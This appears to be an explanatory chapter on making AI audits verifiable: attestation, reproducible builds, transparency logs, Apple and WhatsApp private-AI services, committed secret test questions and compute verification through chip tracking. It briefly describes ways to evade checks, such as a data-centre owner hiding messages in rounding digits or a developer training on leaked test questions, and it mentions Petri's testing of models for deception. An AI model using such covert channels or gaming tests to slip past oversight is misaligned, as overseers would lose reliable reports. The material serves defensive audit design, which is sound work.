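| **Speed** | About 40 to 90 times the work of running a large model in the newest systems, and up to about 100,000 times with general tools on tiny models | 1.05 to 2.13 times in older tests on image classifiers; about 48 times the cost of a GPU in the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, which ran on ordinary processors |
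| **What people have to trust** | The mathematics, the proof software and the choice of statement to prove | The chip maker and its keys, the chip's design, the physical security of the machine and whoever approved the software |
| **Maturity** | Research prototypes; the first proofs for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters came in 2026 | Commercial products already use them for private AI services; audits of the largest models remain untested |
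| **What a breach exposes** | A flaw in the checking could let a false claim pass without revealing the data; a flaw in the hiding could reveal weights or chats; the company's own copies remain at risk | Chats, weights and test questions inside the TEE; an attacker with the keys could also sign false reports |

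## How audit tools can themselves be inspected

An attestation shows which program a chip loaded into its trusted execution environment (TEE), but not what the program does. Gloria Z points out that a user who knows a service's software ran unaltered must still find out whether it protects her data or keeps all of it.

Suppose our chatbot company and its auditor agree that a program inside a TEE will go through last month's chats and report how often weapons requests got past the filter. If the company writes the program, the auditor has to worry that the result is rigged, for example by skipping languages in which the filter works badly or counting a request that crashed the server as blocked. If the auditor writes it, the company and its users have to worry that the program could secretly send the auditor a copy of every chat that mentions a certain politician, even if its count is correct.

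Both sides therefore need to know what the program does and whether it is the one that ran. They can use the same checks to find out.

### From source code to result

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into instructions, which a computer runs to produce a result. Someone can cheat at any of these steps.

The source code itself may contain the trick. The usual check is code review, in which people who didn't write the code read it line by line. Our counting program might be only a few hundred lines long, but it probably relies on free software libraries with many thousands more, and reviewers can miss things. In 2024, a contributor who had spent more than two years gaining other programmers' trust hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many versions of Linux. Part of it was inside files that looked like damaged test data.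 An engineer discovered it only because he noticed logins taking half a second longer than usual.

Someone can also publish harmless source code but distribute a program compiled from different code. In 2020, investigators found that attackers had broken into the build system of SolarWinds, an American maker of network software. The attackers left the stored source code unchanged and added a backdoor while SolarWinds' computers were compiling the program. About 18,000 customers installed the compromised version.

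A reproducible build can catch the substitution of a program that doesn't match the audit tool's published source. The company, the auditor and anyone else can compile the source separately and compare fingerprints of the results. Normally these would differ even if everyone was honest, because compilers often record the time, the names of folders or the order in which they read the files. The programmers have to keep these details constant and specify the exact version of every tool. Unaltered builds then have the same fingerprint, so even a single changed instruction can be detected.

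Everyone who builds an audit tool from its source code may be using the same corrupted compiler. The programmer Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler could secretly add a backdoor to other programs and to new versions of itself, with no trace in anyone's source code. Using several unrelated compilers makes this attack much harder.

Reproducible builds take work, and some private AI services have started without them. Tinfoil (2025), which sells such a service, described a system in which GitHub, a code-sharing website, automatically compiles Tinfoil's published source and records the program's fingerprint in a public log. Users can then see which source code the program is supposed to come from, but they have to trust that GitHub's computers compiled that code without altering it. Tinfoil said it was developing reproducible builds to remove that need.

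The company could also show everyone a good program and run a different one. Attestation catches this if the chip's measurement of the running program does not match the fingerprint that the reviewers obtained.

Finally, the company could change the result, perhaps from 3% to 0.3%. To prevent this, the program can create a secret signing key inside the TEE and sign its result. The attestation includes the matching public key, so the auditor can confirm that the signature came from the approved program. The program should also sign the run number and a fingerprint of the chats it read. Otherwise, the company could run it on ten samples and report only the most favorable result.

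A signature doesn't stop the program from leaking chats. To prevent leaks, the two sides need to agree on exactly what can leave the TEE, such as a single percentage rounded to one decimal place, and block every other route out.

### Finding one release among a million

A company that updates its software every week will accumulate hundreds of releases, and the auditor needs to know that each one is available for inspection. A transparency log is a public record to which the company can add releases, but nobody can remove one without being detected. Most such logs use a hash tree, which also lets a company commit to a million chats with one fingerprint.

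Suppose the log contains eight releases. Hashing in pairs reduces their eight fingerprints to four, then two, and finally one, called the root. The log's operator signs and publishes the root. To prove that release 3 is in the log, the operator supplies three fingerprints:

1. The fingerprint of release 4. The checker hashes release 3 and combines the two to get the fingerprint of releases 3 and 4.
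2. The joint fingerprint of releases 1 and 2. Adding it gives the fingerprint of releases 1 to 4.
3. The joint fingerprint of releases 5 to 8. Adding it gives the root.

If the answer matches the published root, release 3 is in the log. The checker never needs to download the other seven releases.

Each additional fingerprint doubles the number of releases a proof can cover, so *k* fingerprints are enough for 2ᵏ releases. Proving that one release is among 1,048,576 (2²⁰) therefore takes 20 fingerprints. With SHA-256, that is 640 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text.

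The tree also lets people check whether earlier entries have been changed. When the log grows from eight releases to 16, the new root is the hash of the old root and the root of the eight new releases. Anyone who saved the old root needs just one more fingerprint to check that the first eight releases are unchanged. Other log lengths can require a few more.

### A special version for one journalist

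Suppose a government secretly orders our chatbot company to copy one journalist's chats. Without a log, the company could run a special version of its software only for her. Researchers who tested the ordinary version would find nothing wrong.

Now suppose the journalist's app refuses to connect to any server whose software isn't in the public log. The company has to log the special version before her app will use it, and anyone watching the log can see the extra entry. The entry contains only a fingerprint, but researchers can ask for the program behind it. If the company refuses, they know something is wrong. If it agrees, they can look for the part that singles her out.

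This makes the special version detectable, but only if somebody checks the log. The company might also persuade the log's operator to keep a second log just for the journalist's phone. Her app would find the special version there, while everyone else saw a log without it. The two logs would have different roots, so comparing them would expose the trick. Independent organisations, usually called witnesses, can do this by signing a new root only if it properly extends the last one they signed. The app would then reject a root that too few witnesses had signed.

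It is easy to leave out part of this checking, as web browsers do. Browsers rely on public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. According to a blog post by Sachde, they don't check that every certificate they see is in the log. Instead, they accept a signed promise from the log's operator, and they require two such promises in case one operator is dishonest.

The company could also leave its software alone and send the journalist's chats to a server it had physically tampered with. To prevent this, the system has to hide who is sending each request until it has chosen a server.

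### What outsiders can check at Apple

Apple uses most of these methods in Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. In *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the original 2024 design, Apple promises to publish the measurements of all the service's software in a public log. A user's device encrypts each request so only servers running logged software can open it. The request passes through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address, and carries a single-use credential that doesn't identify the user. The system that chooses a server therefore can't tell which requests come from the journalist.

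Apple promised to publish the software within 90 days of logging it, so a bad release could in principle run for almost three months before outsiders could examine it. A shorter delay would protect users better, but Apple might want time to fix a flaw before revealing it to attackers.

Apple publishes the compiled programs but only some of the source code, so outsiders can't rebuild the whole system, but they can study the programs that run. Studying the compiled programs avoids the risk that somebody changed the software during compilation. But the work is slower and more specialised, because compiled instructions are much harder to read than source code.

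To help with this work, Apple provides a virtual research environment that lets people run a slightly modified copy of the server software on their own Macs. It also pays for reports of serious flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an outside researcher used this environment to find a flaw that undermined the service's privacy guarantees, and received $150,000. The case is good evidence that opening a system to outsiders can work. But publishing the software didn't by itself make the system safe, and other flaws may exist that nobody has found or reported.

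Users can't inspect Apple's buildings or its chip supply. Apple says it takes high-resolution images of the components before it seals each server, and that an outside observer monitors further checks when the server reaches the data centre. Apple also commissioned an independent auditor to examine its controls over how it sets up the servers. So even one of the most open systems depends partly on an ordinary audit, which the public has to trust.

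In June 2026 Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it runs on equipment from Google, Intel and Nvidia. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component that could be used to steal data must have attestations rooted in at least two independent manufacturers, which would make it harder for a single dishonest chip maker to vouch for false software. Apple also keeps a public-style ledger of the hardware, in which nobody can alter old entries undetected. But it planned to phase in the full protections over the summer, so early users had to rely on some that were not yet complete.

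Google was more cautious about openness with its own service, Private AI Compute. An outside auditor reviewed the design for the first release, and Google said it would later add ways for others to verify the service.

### The settings that WhatsApp's measurement missed

WhatsApp's Private Processing tries to solve a similar problem. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them, but a model has to read them to write a summary. Meta therefore runs the model in a TEE.

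Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper last updated in October 2026, describes which parts of the system outsiders can inspect. Meta promises to let eligible researchers examine all the programs, along with lists of approved servers and withdrawn software. The AI models and their system prompts, the standing instructions for how a model should behave, remain private. The log contains their fingerprints, so outsiders can see that a prompt has changed but can't read the new version.

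Researchers can read the programs that control what leaves the TEE, so it matters less than it might seem that the model and its prompt are private. Web search is an important exception. If a user asks about something recent, the model can send Meta up to five unencrypted search queries of up to 100 characters each. Meta says it doesn't link the queries to the user's identity. The user can read each query and turn search off. But 100 characters are enough for a name, a town and an illness, and a private model following a private prompt chooses the words.

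Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps the log. According to Meta's paper, it is a simple signed list rather than a hash tree. Each entry has a date and a number one higher than the previous entry's, so a missing number would be suspicious. But users can't get the short mathematical proofs described above, so they have to trust Cloudflare more than they would have to trust the operator of a hash tree.

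Before launching WhatsApp's Private Processing, Meta hired Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses in it. The resulting report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues from 12 weeks of work, eight of them high-severity. Several of the worst arose because the measurement did not cover something that could change the system's behaviour.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a settings file that the system loaded after the chip had finished measuring its software. A malicious employee at Meta could have used the file to load extra software that copied every message to a secret server, and users' phones would still have received a valid attestation. Meta responded by strictly limiting what the settings could contain.

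The measurement also left out the tables an operating system uses to identify attached hardware. Whoever ran the server could have described a nonexistent device in them, and the system would have given it access to protected memory. Meta changed the startup process so that altering the tables changes the measurement.

Two other flaws involved the attestation. The phone relied on the chip's built-in software to report whether it had the latest security fixes, although a compromised version could report this falsely. The phone now checks the manufacturer's certificate. The attestation also didn't include a fresh random number from the phone, so an attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its attestation and keys and used them on a fake server indefinitely.

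Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues before the launch and partly fixed four. It left the other eight, which Trail of Bits rated as minor or informational, and explained why. Outsiders still had trouble reproducing the complete system from its source.

The review suggests that our counting program's measurement must cover every file and setting that could affect the result or let data out. The program must treat anything that can't be included, such as the date, as though an attacker had supplied it. An auditor can test this by changing each setting in turn and checking that either the measurement changes or the program refuses to run. Trail of Bits found that tests with deliberately bad inputs could have caught many of WhatsApp's problems.

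NCC Group (2025), another security firm, reviewed the same service, including templates for the system prompts used in summaries. It has therefore seen some of what Meta withholds from other researchers, though everyone else has to rely on its account of the findings.

### Lessons from nuclear inspections

Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with using trusted execution environments (TEEs) to govern AI is that hardware is hard to inspect. People can check a program by recompiling it, but they can't easily check that a chip contains only what its manufacturer says it does. Nuclear arms inspectors have spent decades on a similar problem.

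Suppose a country promises to dismantle a warhead and presents a sealed container. A foreign inspector can measure its radiation to check that a warhead is inside. But detailed measurements could reveal how the weapon works, and nuclear states have promised not to help others build one. The host country fears that the detector will record secrets, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged the detector to pass an empty container or a fake warhead.

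Their solution is an information barrier, which consists of a detector and a small computer in a closed case. The computer compares the measurement with limits that both countries have agreed on, then turns on a green or red light. Nobody sees the measurement itself. Britain and Norway began working together on such equipment in 2007 and built a prototype to check whether an object contained weapons-grade plutonium.

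Experts from both countries design the equipment together, using parts simple enough for both to understand. They then make several identical units. The inspector chooses one at random to measure the warhead and takes others away to dismantle. The inspector can't dismantle the unit used on the warhead, because its memory might still contain secrets.

With ten units, the inspector can use one and take apart the other nine. If the host has rigged one of the ten, the inspector has a 90% chance of finding it and a 10% chance of using it. If the host has rigged two or more, the inspector will take apart at least one of them, and will catch the host if the examination is thorough enough to spot the change. The host must also let the inspector choose at random, for example by rolling dice in front of everyone, and both sides must guard the units until the measurement.

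A single yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but an inspector who could repeat the measurement with a different limit each time could place a secret figure in one of 1,024 ranges after ten answers. The two sides therefore have to fix the limits and the number of measurements beforehand, just as an auditor using differential privacy needs a fixed privacy budget.

An AI audit could borrow much of this. Our counting program could report only whether fewer than 1% of weapons requests got past the filter, and the auditor could randomly choose which servers to use and which to take apart. But a "yes" wouldn't distinguish a failure rate of 0.9% from one of 0.01%, and a regulator might reasonably want to know which. AI chips are also far harder to examine than the simple electronics in a radiation detector. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors, so even an inspector who takes one apart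 might miss a small change.

### Open test software and secret questions

Much of the software used to test AI models is already open source. The UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, in 2024. A test in Inspect combines a set of questions or tasks, a procedure for putting them to the model, and a scorer that marks the answers. Inspect saves a detailed log of each run.

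Because the code is public, another evaluator can repeat a test with the same settings and find out whether a surprising score came from the model or the software. For example, if the right answer to a multiple-choice question is B and the scorer looks for that letter anywhere in the response, it will mark "Because of the heat, A" as correct. Someone could spot this error in a minute by reading the scorer's code, but probably never from the final percentage alone.

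Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests how models behave in longer conversations. One AI model plays the users and invents a setting for the model being tested, such as a company with suspicious accounts. A second model reads the conversation and scores it for problems such as deception. Anthropic published the software with 111 starting instructions and tried the instructions on 14 models from several developers.

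Openness is especially useful here because Anthropic was comparing its own models with its competitors'. A rival can read the scoring instructions, use a different model as the judge and see whether Claude still does as well. Repeating the test exactly is harder, because the conversation can take a different course each time and a developer may withdraw a model. If the conversations are saved, others can at least repeat the scoring. Since the users and companies in them are invented, publishing them also exposes far less private information than publishing real chats would.

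Published test questions soon become poor tests, because a developer can train its model on them, sometimes by accident if it collects training data from the public web. The auditor could publish the software and keep the questions secret, but the public can't tell whether secret questions are sensible, and the developer may suspect the auditor of dropping questions that the model answered well.

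### Fixing the questions in advance

The auditor can settle part of this dispute by committing to the secret questions before the test:

1. The auditor writes 1,000 questions, the scoring rules and the pass mark, adds a secret random number to each item, and combines their fingerprints in a hash tree.
2. The auditor publishes the root in a public log, which fixes the date.
3. The auditor runs the test and announces the result.
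4. When the questions are no longer useful, the auditor publishes them with the random numbers. Anyone can recalculate the root and confirm that nothing has changed.

This proves that the auditor didn't change the questions after seeing the answers, but not that the questions were good. To let others check their quality, the auditor could reveal a random 100 of the 1,000 questions straight away and keep the other 900 for later. Somebody else, or a public lottery, should choose the 100 so that the auditor can't reveal only the best ones. If 50 of the 1,000 questions were faulty, the chance of the 100 including none of them would be less than 1%.

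A dishonest auditor could still commit to ten tests and reveal only the one that gave the result it wanted. A public log makes this visible if the rules require the auditor to eventually open every commitment, including those for abandoned tests.

It is harder to hide the test questions from the company being audited. If the auditor sends them to a model on the company's own servers, the company can record them and train its next model to answer them. The auditor could use each question only once, which is expensive, or run the test in a trusted execution environment (TEE) that neither side can read, as in a trial with GPT-2.

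Some test questions, such as those that would help somebody make a biological weapon, should probably never become public. The auditor could instead show them to a second auditor or a government laboratory, which would check them against the commitment. Other people would have to trust whoever did the checking, but the auditor couldn't pass off an altered test as the original.

### A checklist for an inspectable audit tool

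Few audits will need to meet all of these requirements. For example, dismantling servers makes little sense when auditing a small company's chatbot, but it might be justified under an agreement between rival states.

| Design requirement | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Both sides can read all the source code, including libraries and scoring rules | The program skips awkward cases or contains a hidden collector |
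| Separate organisations compile the source and get the identical program | Someone adds code during compilation |
| The measurement covers every file and setting that affects behaviour, and the program distrusts everything else | Someone turns off a filter or loads extra software while the attestation still looks valid |
| Every attestation answers a fresh random number and proves which security fixes the chip has | An attacker reuses an old attestation or hides a known flaw |
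| Apps refuse software that isn't in a public log, and independent witnesses compare the log's roots | The company gives one user a special version, or the log's operator shows that user a separate log |
| The system chooses a server without knowing who the user is | The company steers one person's chats to a compromised machine |
| The program signs each result with the run number and fingerprints of the program and data | The company edits the result or reports only its best run |
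| Both sides fix the form of the answer and the number of questions in advance | The program smuggles out chats, or the auditor pieces together a secret from many small answers |
| The inspector chooses at random which equipment to use and which to dismantle | The owner prepares one rigged machine for the inspection |
| The auditor commits to the questions, scoring rules and pass mark, and later opens every commitment | The auditor changes the test after seeing the answers or hides unwelcome results |
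| Outsiders can test the tool, publish flaws and earn rewards | A mistake survives because only the designers and their hired reviewers looked for it |

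## Checking data centres and chips without exposing their owners

Attestations and cryptographic proofs cover only the machines that produce them, so a company can let outsiders inspect every audit tool it uses and still train an undeclared model at a site its auditor doesn't know about. To find out whether the company has other machines, an auditor has to keep track of the chips. This tracking is part of compute verification, which means checking how people use AI chips and data centres, usually against the owners' declarations.

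Much of the research concerns treaties. Suppose two rival countries agree that neither will train a model above a certain size without telling the other. Each will want to check the other's data centres, but neither will let foreign inspectors copy its model weights or read its military files or its citizens' chats. A regulator checking a domestic company has a similar problem, though usually with less suspicion on both sides.

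### Why inspectors start with the chips

Training a large model takes data, algorithms and computing power. An engineer can copy data and algorithms onto a disk, and nobody can count the copies. Computing power comes from chips, which are physical objects, and a large model needs thousands of them running for weeks. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) argues that this makes computing power easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a note in a Harvard law journal, adds that computing power is measurable and its supply highly concentrated.

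These advantages may shrink. Harack and colleagues note that the best gaming processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. They also assume, to be cautious, that developers will learn to spread training over many small data centres, and that better algorithms will produce dangerous abilities with less computing power. Each of these would push inspectors towards smaller owners. A system that begins with a few dozen giant data centres could end up covering universities, small firms and people with powerful computers at home.

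### What an inspector can observe

| Source of information | What it can show | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's declarations | What the owner claims the chips did, which gives the inspector something to check | The owner, and any customers it names |
| Satellite images and power connections | That a large site exists, and its rough size | The owner, though outsiders can see these anyway |
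| Power draw | How much computing the site does, and sometimes what kind | The owner, and users if the readings are detailed enough |
| Network traffic | What went into and came out of a group of chips | Users, if anyone can read the traffic |
| Chip location | Whether a chip is where its owner says it is | The owner, including armed forces |
| Customer identity | Who rented the chips | Companies and researchers that don't own data centres |

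More frequent measurements can expose more information. Harack and colleagues warn that taking 1,000 power readings a second can leak data from a chip, even one that uses a trusted execution environment. Power readings averaged over longer periods don't carry that risk, but they still give a good estimate of how much computing took place.

Readings of chips' power, temperature, memory and activity may reveal what kind of computing the chips were doing. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites a demonstration in which Hausenloy and Li gave such readings to the AI model Claude, which classified whether the chips were training a model or running one, and how large the model was.

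### A checking scheme for two rivals

Cankaya's 2026 working paper, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, and the report by Harack and colleagues propose similar ways to check declarations without showing anyone the data. Suppose one country owns the data centre and the other sends the inspector. The scheme would work roughly like this:

1. Both countries inspect the building. They confirm that it contains the declared chips, wired as declared, and install cameras and sensors to detect later changes.
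2. The owner declares what the chips do. One entry might read, "From 2 to 3 o'clock, this group of chips answered users' questions with model A."
3. Devices on the network cables copy everything that enters or leaves each group of chips and turn it into hash commitments. The inspector receives only these fingerprints, and the owner keeps the data.
4. The inspector picks some fingerprints at random. By then, the owner can no longer change the data behind them.
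5. The owner puts the matching data into a sealed facility that both countries trust. Computers there check the data against the fingerprints, run the declared model again on the same questions and compare the answers.
6. The facility reports a match or a mismatch and deletes the data.

An owner that can't produce the data fails the check. If the new answers differ from the recorded ones, the owner may have lied about the model, or equipment may have failed. The two countries therefore need to agree in advance how to investigate.

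The papers differ on where to put the sealed facility. Harack and colleagues would build a single facility in neutral territory. The two countries would then have only one building to guard, but it would handle the secrets of both. Cankaya would put a small facility, perhaps three racks of servers, inside each of the owner's data centres, so that confidential data never leaves the site even in encrypted form. But Cankaya concedes that every extra facility is another place where secrets could leak to the inspector.

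Cankaya also tries to avoid any chip that both countries would have to trust. The owner, the inspector and a third party each supply their own computers, and all three sets receive the same data. The facility releases a result only if all three outputs match. A rigged computer could therefore block a result but couldn't falsify one by itself. Simple glass splitters copy the light in the fibre-optic cables, so each side sees exactly what the other receives. Both can check a splitter under a microscope, which they can't do with a modern processor.

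The inspector's computer could still leak a secret bit by bit through deliberate disagreements, so the two sides have to agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

The rounding differences that complicate cryptographic proofs also make it hard to repeat a calculation exactly. An owner could use these small differences to hide messages in the last digits of its results. Cankaya argues that a computer can reproduce the original rounding exactly if the owner records the type of chip, the software, how the chips shared the work and how many requests they processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a 4-billion-parameter model, though the software still needs to become much faster. But Harack and colleagues say exact repetition may be difficult.

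Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya wants one that countries could install within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the chips it monitors. Harack and colleagues think states can't verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing today but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Five years seems more realistic, since Cankaya's list of unsolved problems includes how to install the network devices securely and how to supply them with power.

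### Whose privacy the scheme protects

The scheme protects the two countries from each other better than it protects people from their own government. Cankaya's worst case treats each government and all its companies as a single party, so it does not consider users' interests separately. If both governments agreed to look for political dissent, the sealed facility could search the sampled chats for it. The search software can be changed without changing the equipment, which Cankaya presents as an advantage.

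The owner also has to keep the data behind the fingerprints, or be able to recreate it, for as long as the inspector may ask for it. Cankaya would like inspectors to be able to re-examine old records with better software, because a cheat can't predict what future software will detect. But our chatbot company, which promises to delete data after 30 days, would then have to store it indefinitely. The two sides could instead require the inspector to choose within a week what to inspect, and let the owner delete everything else. They would lose the chance to re-examine old records, but there would be much less data for a court to demand or a thief to steal.

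Cankaya's design would also monitor employees, continuously tracking who enters a data centre and which devices they touch. That is reasonable for people who could disable the equipment, but an employer could also use the recordings to see who spoke to whom and how long people took for lunch. The inspector needs to know only about access to protected equipment, so the system could delete the rest quickly.

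As a partial remedy for checks within one country, Harack and colleagues suggest that the regulator could build the sealed facility and invite industry and civil society groups to verify it themselves. If a privacy group could examine the search software and block new searches, users would have some of the protection that a rival state gives itself.

### How many declarations to check

The inspector can leave almost all of the records unopened. If 1% of the declarations are false, and each check reliably detects a false one, the chance that 300 random checks find at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The calculation is the same as in the tests of the weapons filter, and the result hardly depends on the total number of declarations, so an inspector with a million declarations can leave 999,700 of them unopened. Only the sealed facility processes the other 300, so no person has to read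 them.

A much rarer violation is harder to find. If one declaration in 1,000 is false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding a false one. If a single declaration among a million is false, they will almost certainly miss it.

Cankaya works this out for a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day. With 100 more chips producing cryptographic proofs, an inspector could check about 11,000 requests daily, or one in 1.6 million. If none failed, the inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules, though that could still be nearly 5 million requests. The calculation uses a slower proof system than the newest ones, so the same 100 chips could probably check more now.

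Random checks work better for some rules than for others. Training a large model takes an enormous number of steps, so a company that hides it among its declared work has to falsify many records, and random checks will probably find one. But a terrorist might need only a few conversations to get help with a weapon, and random checks could miss them. Harack and colleagues say that preventing such misuse might require closely examining a large share of all use, which would bring back the mass scanning that sampling was supposed to avoid.

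Honest errors also limit how many checks an inspector can make. If one honest declaration in 1,000 fails a check because of a fault, an inspector who makes 300 checks will get at least one false alarm in about a quarter of audits. Each false alarm may lead someone to open data that would otherwise have stayed closed. Doubling the number of checks to catch rarer cheating also doubles the average number of false alarms, unless the equipment becomes more reliable.

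Cankaya thinks a moderate chance of detection can still deter a state that wants to keep its cheating secret. Such a state must weigh the gains from cheating against the chance and consequences of being found out. It must also evade every check, since the inspector needs to catch it only once. Deterrence is weaker if the state can plausibly blame a broken cable.

### A hundred missing chips

Random checks of declarations can't find work that nobody declared. Suppose a country owns 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. It declares 9,900 and hides the other 100. Together, the hidden chips can perform 10¹⁷ operations a second, so they would reach 10²⁴ operations in

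10²⁴ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds

or about 116 days. Real training rarely uses more than about 40% of a chip's top speed, which would stretch this to a little over nine months.

That is a tenth of the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Even at full speed, the hidden chips would need more than three years to reach that threshold. Whether an inspector can ignore them depends on what a smaller model can do, and if algorithms keep improving, inspectors will be able to tolerate fewer missing chips.

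A hundred chips would be hard to find from outside. In the declared data centre, they would add about 1% to its power use, which ordinary changes in the workload would hide. In a separate building, they might need 150 kilowatts, about as much as a supermarket.

The inspector therefore needs a list of chips from someone other than the owner, such as the manufacturer's sales records. With all 10,000 serial numbers, the inspector could ask to see 300 chips chosen at random, and would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the missing 100. A complete count is also practical, because 10,000 chips fill only 1,250 servers at eight to a server. Either way, the inspector sees serial numbers and locations but learns nothing about what users asked.

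The inspector has to enter the building, which may be unacceptable at a military site. Sales records miss chips that smugglers brought into the country under somebody else's name, and whoever keeps the records can see every buyer's purchases.

Declared chips can also do undeclared work. The network devices should detect the results leaving, but the owner might send them out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks blocking every such channel is unrealistic, and aims to make them too slow for large-scale cheating to be practical. The inspector could also fill a machine's spare memory with random data and ask for pieces of it back at unpredictable moments. If the machine answers fast enough, it has no room for a hidden model. Filling the working memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes, and filling the disks would take hours, so nobody would want to do this constantly.

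### What cloud providers record about their customers

Many developers rent chips from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposed that these providers help regulators by keeping records, verifying what customers do and acting against those who break the rules. It argued that providers already have most of the information they need to estimate how much computing a job used and whether it was training a large model. To bill a customer, a provider has to know how many chips the customer rented and for how long.

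Identifying the customer takes more effort. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have required American providers to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. According to Lu, each report would have included the customer's name, address, email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses, as well as how the customer paid and where the money came from. The rule partly implemented an order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

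The size at which a training run must be reported largely determines who is exposed. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and runs at 40% of its top speed. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size California's 2025 law uses to define a frontier model, would cost about $140 million. Only a few companies could afford that, and regulators would already know most of them. A run of 10²⁴ operations would cost about $1.4 million, within reach of a start-up or a well-funded university laboratory.

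A customer could avoid the limit by splitting a job among several accounts or using a shell company. To catch this, providers would have to share and compare their customers' payment details and internet addresses. That would create a shared record of who is doing AI research, and much of it would describe people well below the limit. Providers can reduce the exposure by reporting only customers above the limit and deleting the identity records of the others once they close their accounts.

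Customer checks also affect some AI developers and researchers more than others. The richest developers own many of their chips, so a rule for cloud customers may produce little information about them but detailed records of their smaller competitors. The 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers, so it would have required records on a researcher in Nairobi but not on one in Boston doing the same work.

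### Tracking where chips go

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have moved some there through other countries. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and House members introduced a matching bill. As introduced, it would require export-controlled chips to have a way to verify their location within six months of the bill becoming law. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

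One way to verify a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A trusted server sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. Slow equipment can only make a chip seem further away than it is. Using several servers can narrow down the area. However, a thief who extracted the chip's key could answer from another machine.

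This method can be much less intrusive than satellite tracking. A regulator who wants to know whether a chip has left Malaysia doesn't need its street address, so the system could report only whether the chip's answer came from an approved country. The location of a chip in a large data centre reveals where the owner's property is, but almost nothing about the people using the service. If the law also covered gaming processors, their locations would reveal where people live.

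Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, objects to building remote controls into them. In August 2025 it said that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors and shouldn't have any, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. It pointed to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that had a backdoor for the government and turned out to have security flaws. In December it said it was developing optional software for data-centre owners to monitor their chips, including their locations.

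Nvidia's objection is strong against a switch that could turn off a hospital's computers from another country, but weaker against a location check, because a chip can answer a timed message without giving the sender any control over it. Still, a buyer can't easily confirm that the chip does nothing else. Harack and colleagues say nobody can verify the full structure of a finished leading chip, except perhaps by destroying it. They expect rival states to find any new mechanism inside AI chips hard to accept for the same reason, and consider simpler devices outside the chip more promising.

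On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that there was a backdoor, but in the following weeks Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. This suggests that a tracking rule meant to stop smuggling can also reduce legal sales, and it may speed up China's move to chips that American inspectors can't track.

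Armed forces have a particular reason to hide their data centres, because an enemy that knew the locations could bomb them. Harack and colleagues suggest putting small data centres in sealed shipping containers. Both countries would inspect a container before its owner moved it to a secret place, and it would then keep sending evidence through the owner's network. But an inspector could still locate the container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and timing when the container's sensors registered it. Harack and colleagues suggest shielding and less precise sensors to prevent this, and call the whole idea highly speculative.

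### What the US Constitution may allow

Lu asks which of these checks American courts would allow if the government monitored cloud providers. The note separates objective measures, such as how much computing power a customer used or how long a training run lasted, from the contents of the customer's files.

Lu thinks the Fourth Amendment probably doesn't protect usage figures, because they are the kind of business records that the third-party doctrine leaves unprotected. The contents deserve more protection, especially if the customer encrypted them. Lu compares encryption to locking a briefcase, which shows that the owner wants to keep others out. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption is like writing in another language, which has never given a text extra constitutional protection. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

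The First Amendment limits what a government can make people say. Courts often let it require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if doing so isn't too burdensome. The government could probably make a provider report that a customer used 5,000 chips for 60 days. Lu is more doubtful about the part of the 2024 proposal that depended on whether a model could help with cyberattacks, because the provider may have no reliable way to judge this.

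Forcing cloud providers to decrypt customer data could violate free speech protections. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers keep their own encryption keys, so a provider ordered to inspect those customers' data might first have to write software to break its own protections. American courts have treated some computer code as speech, and Lu argues that such an order would force a company to express a view about privacy that contradicts its promises to customers. The government would then have to show that the order was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Lu thinks it would probably fail, because a general backdoor would expose every customer to catch a few, who could get around it by adding their own encryption.

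This argument is about what courts should decide, and they may not agree. The best-known test ended without a ruling in 2016, when the FBI found another way into an iPhone that it had wanted Apple to unlock. Courts also distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and a decryption tool seems closer to the latter. Lu replies that a provider's encryption does both, because it puts the company's views on privacy into practice. But by that reasoning, a company might gain protection from many rules by advertising that it would never do what they require. The privacy argument seems stronger, and it protects customers directly.

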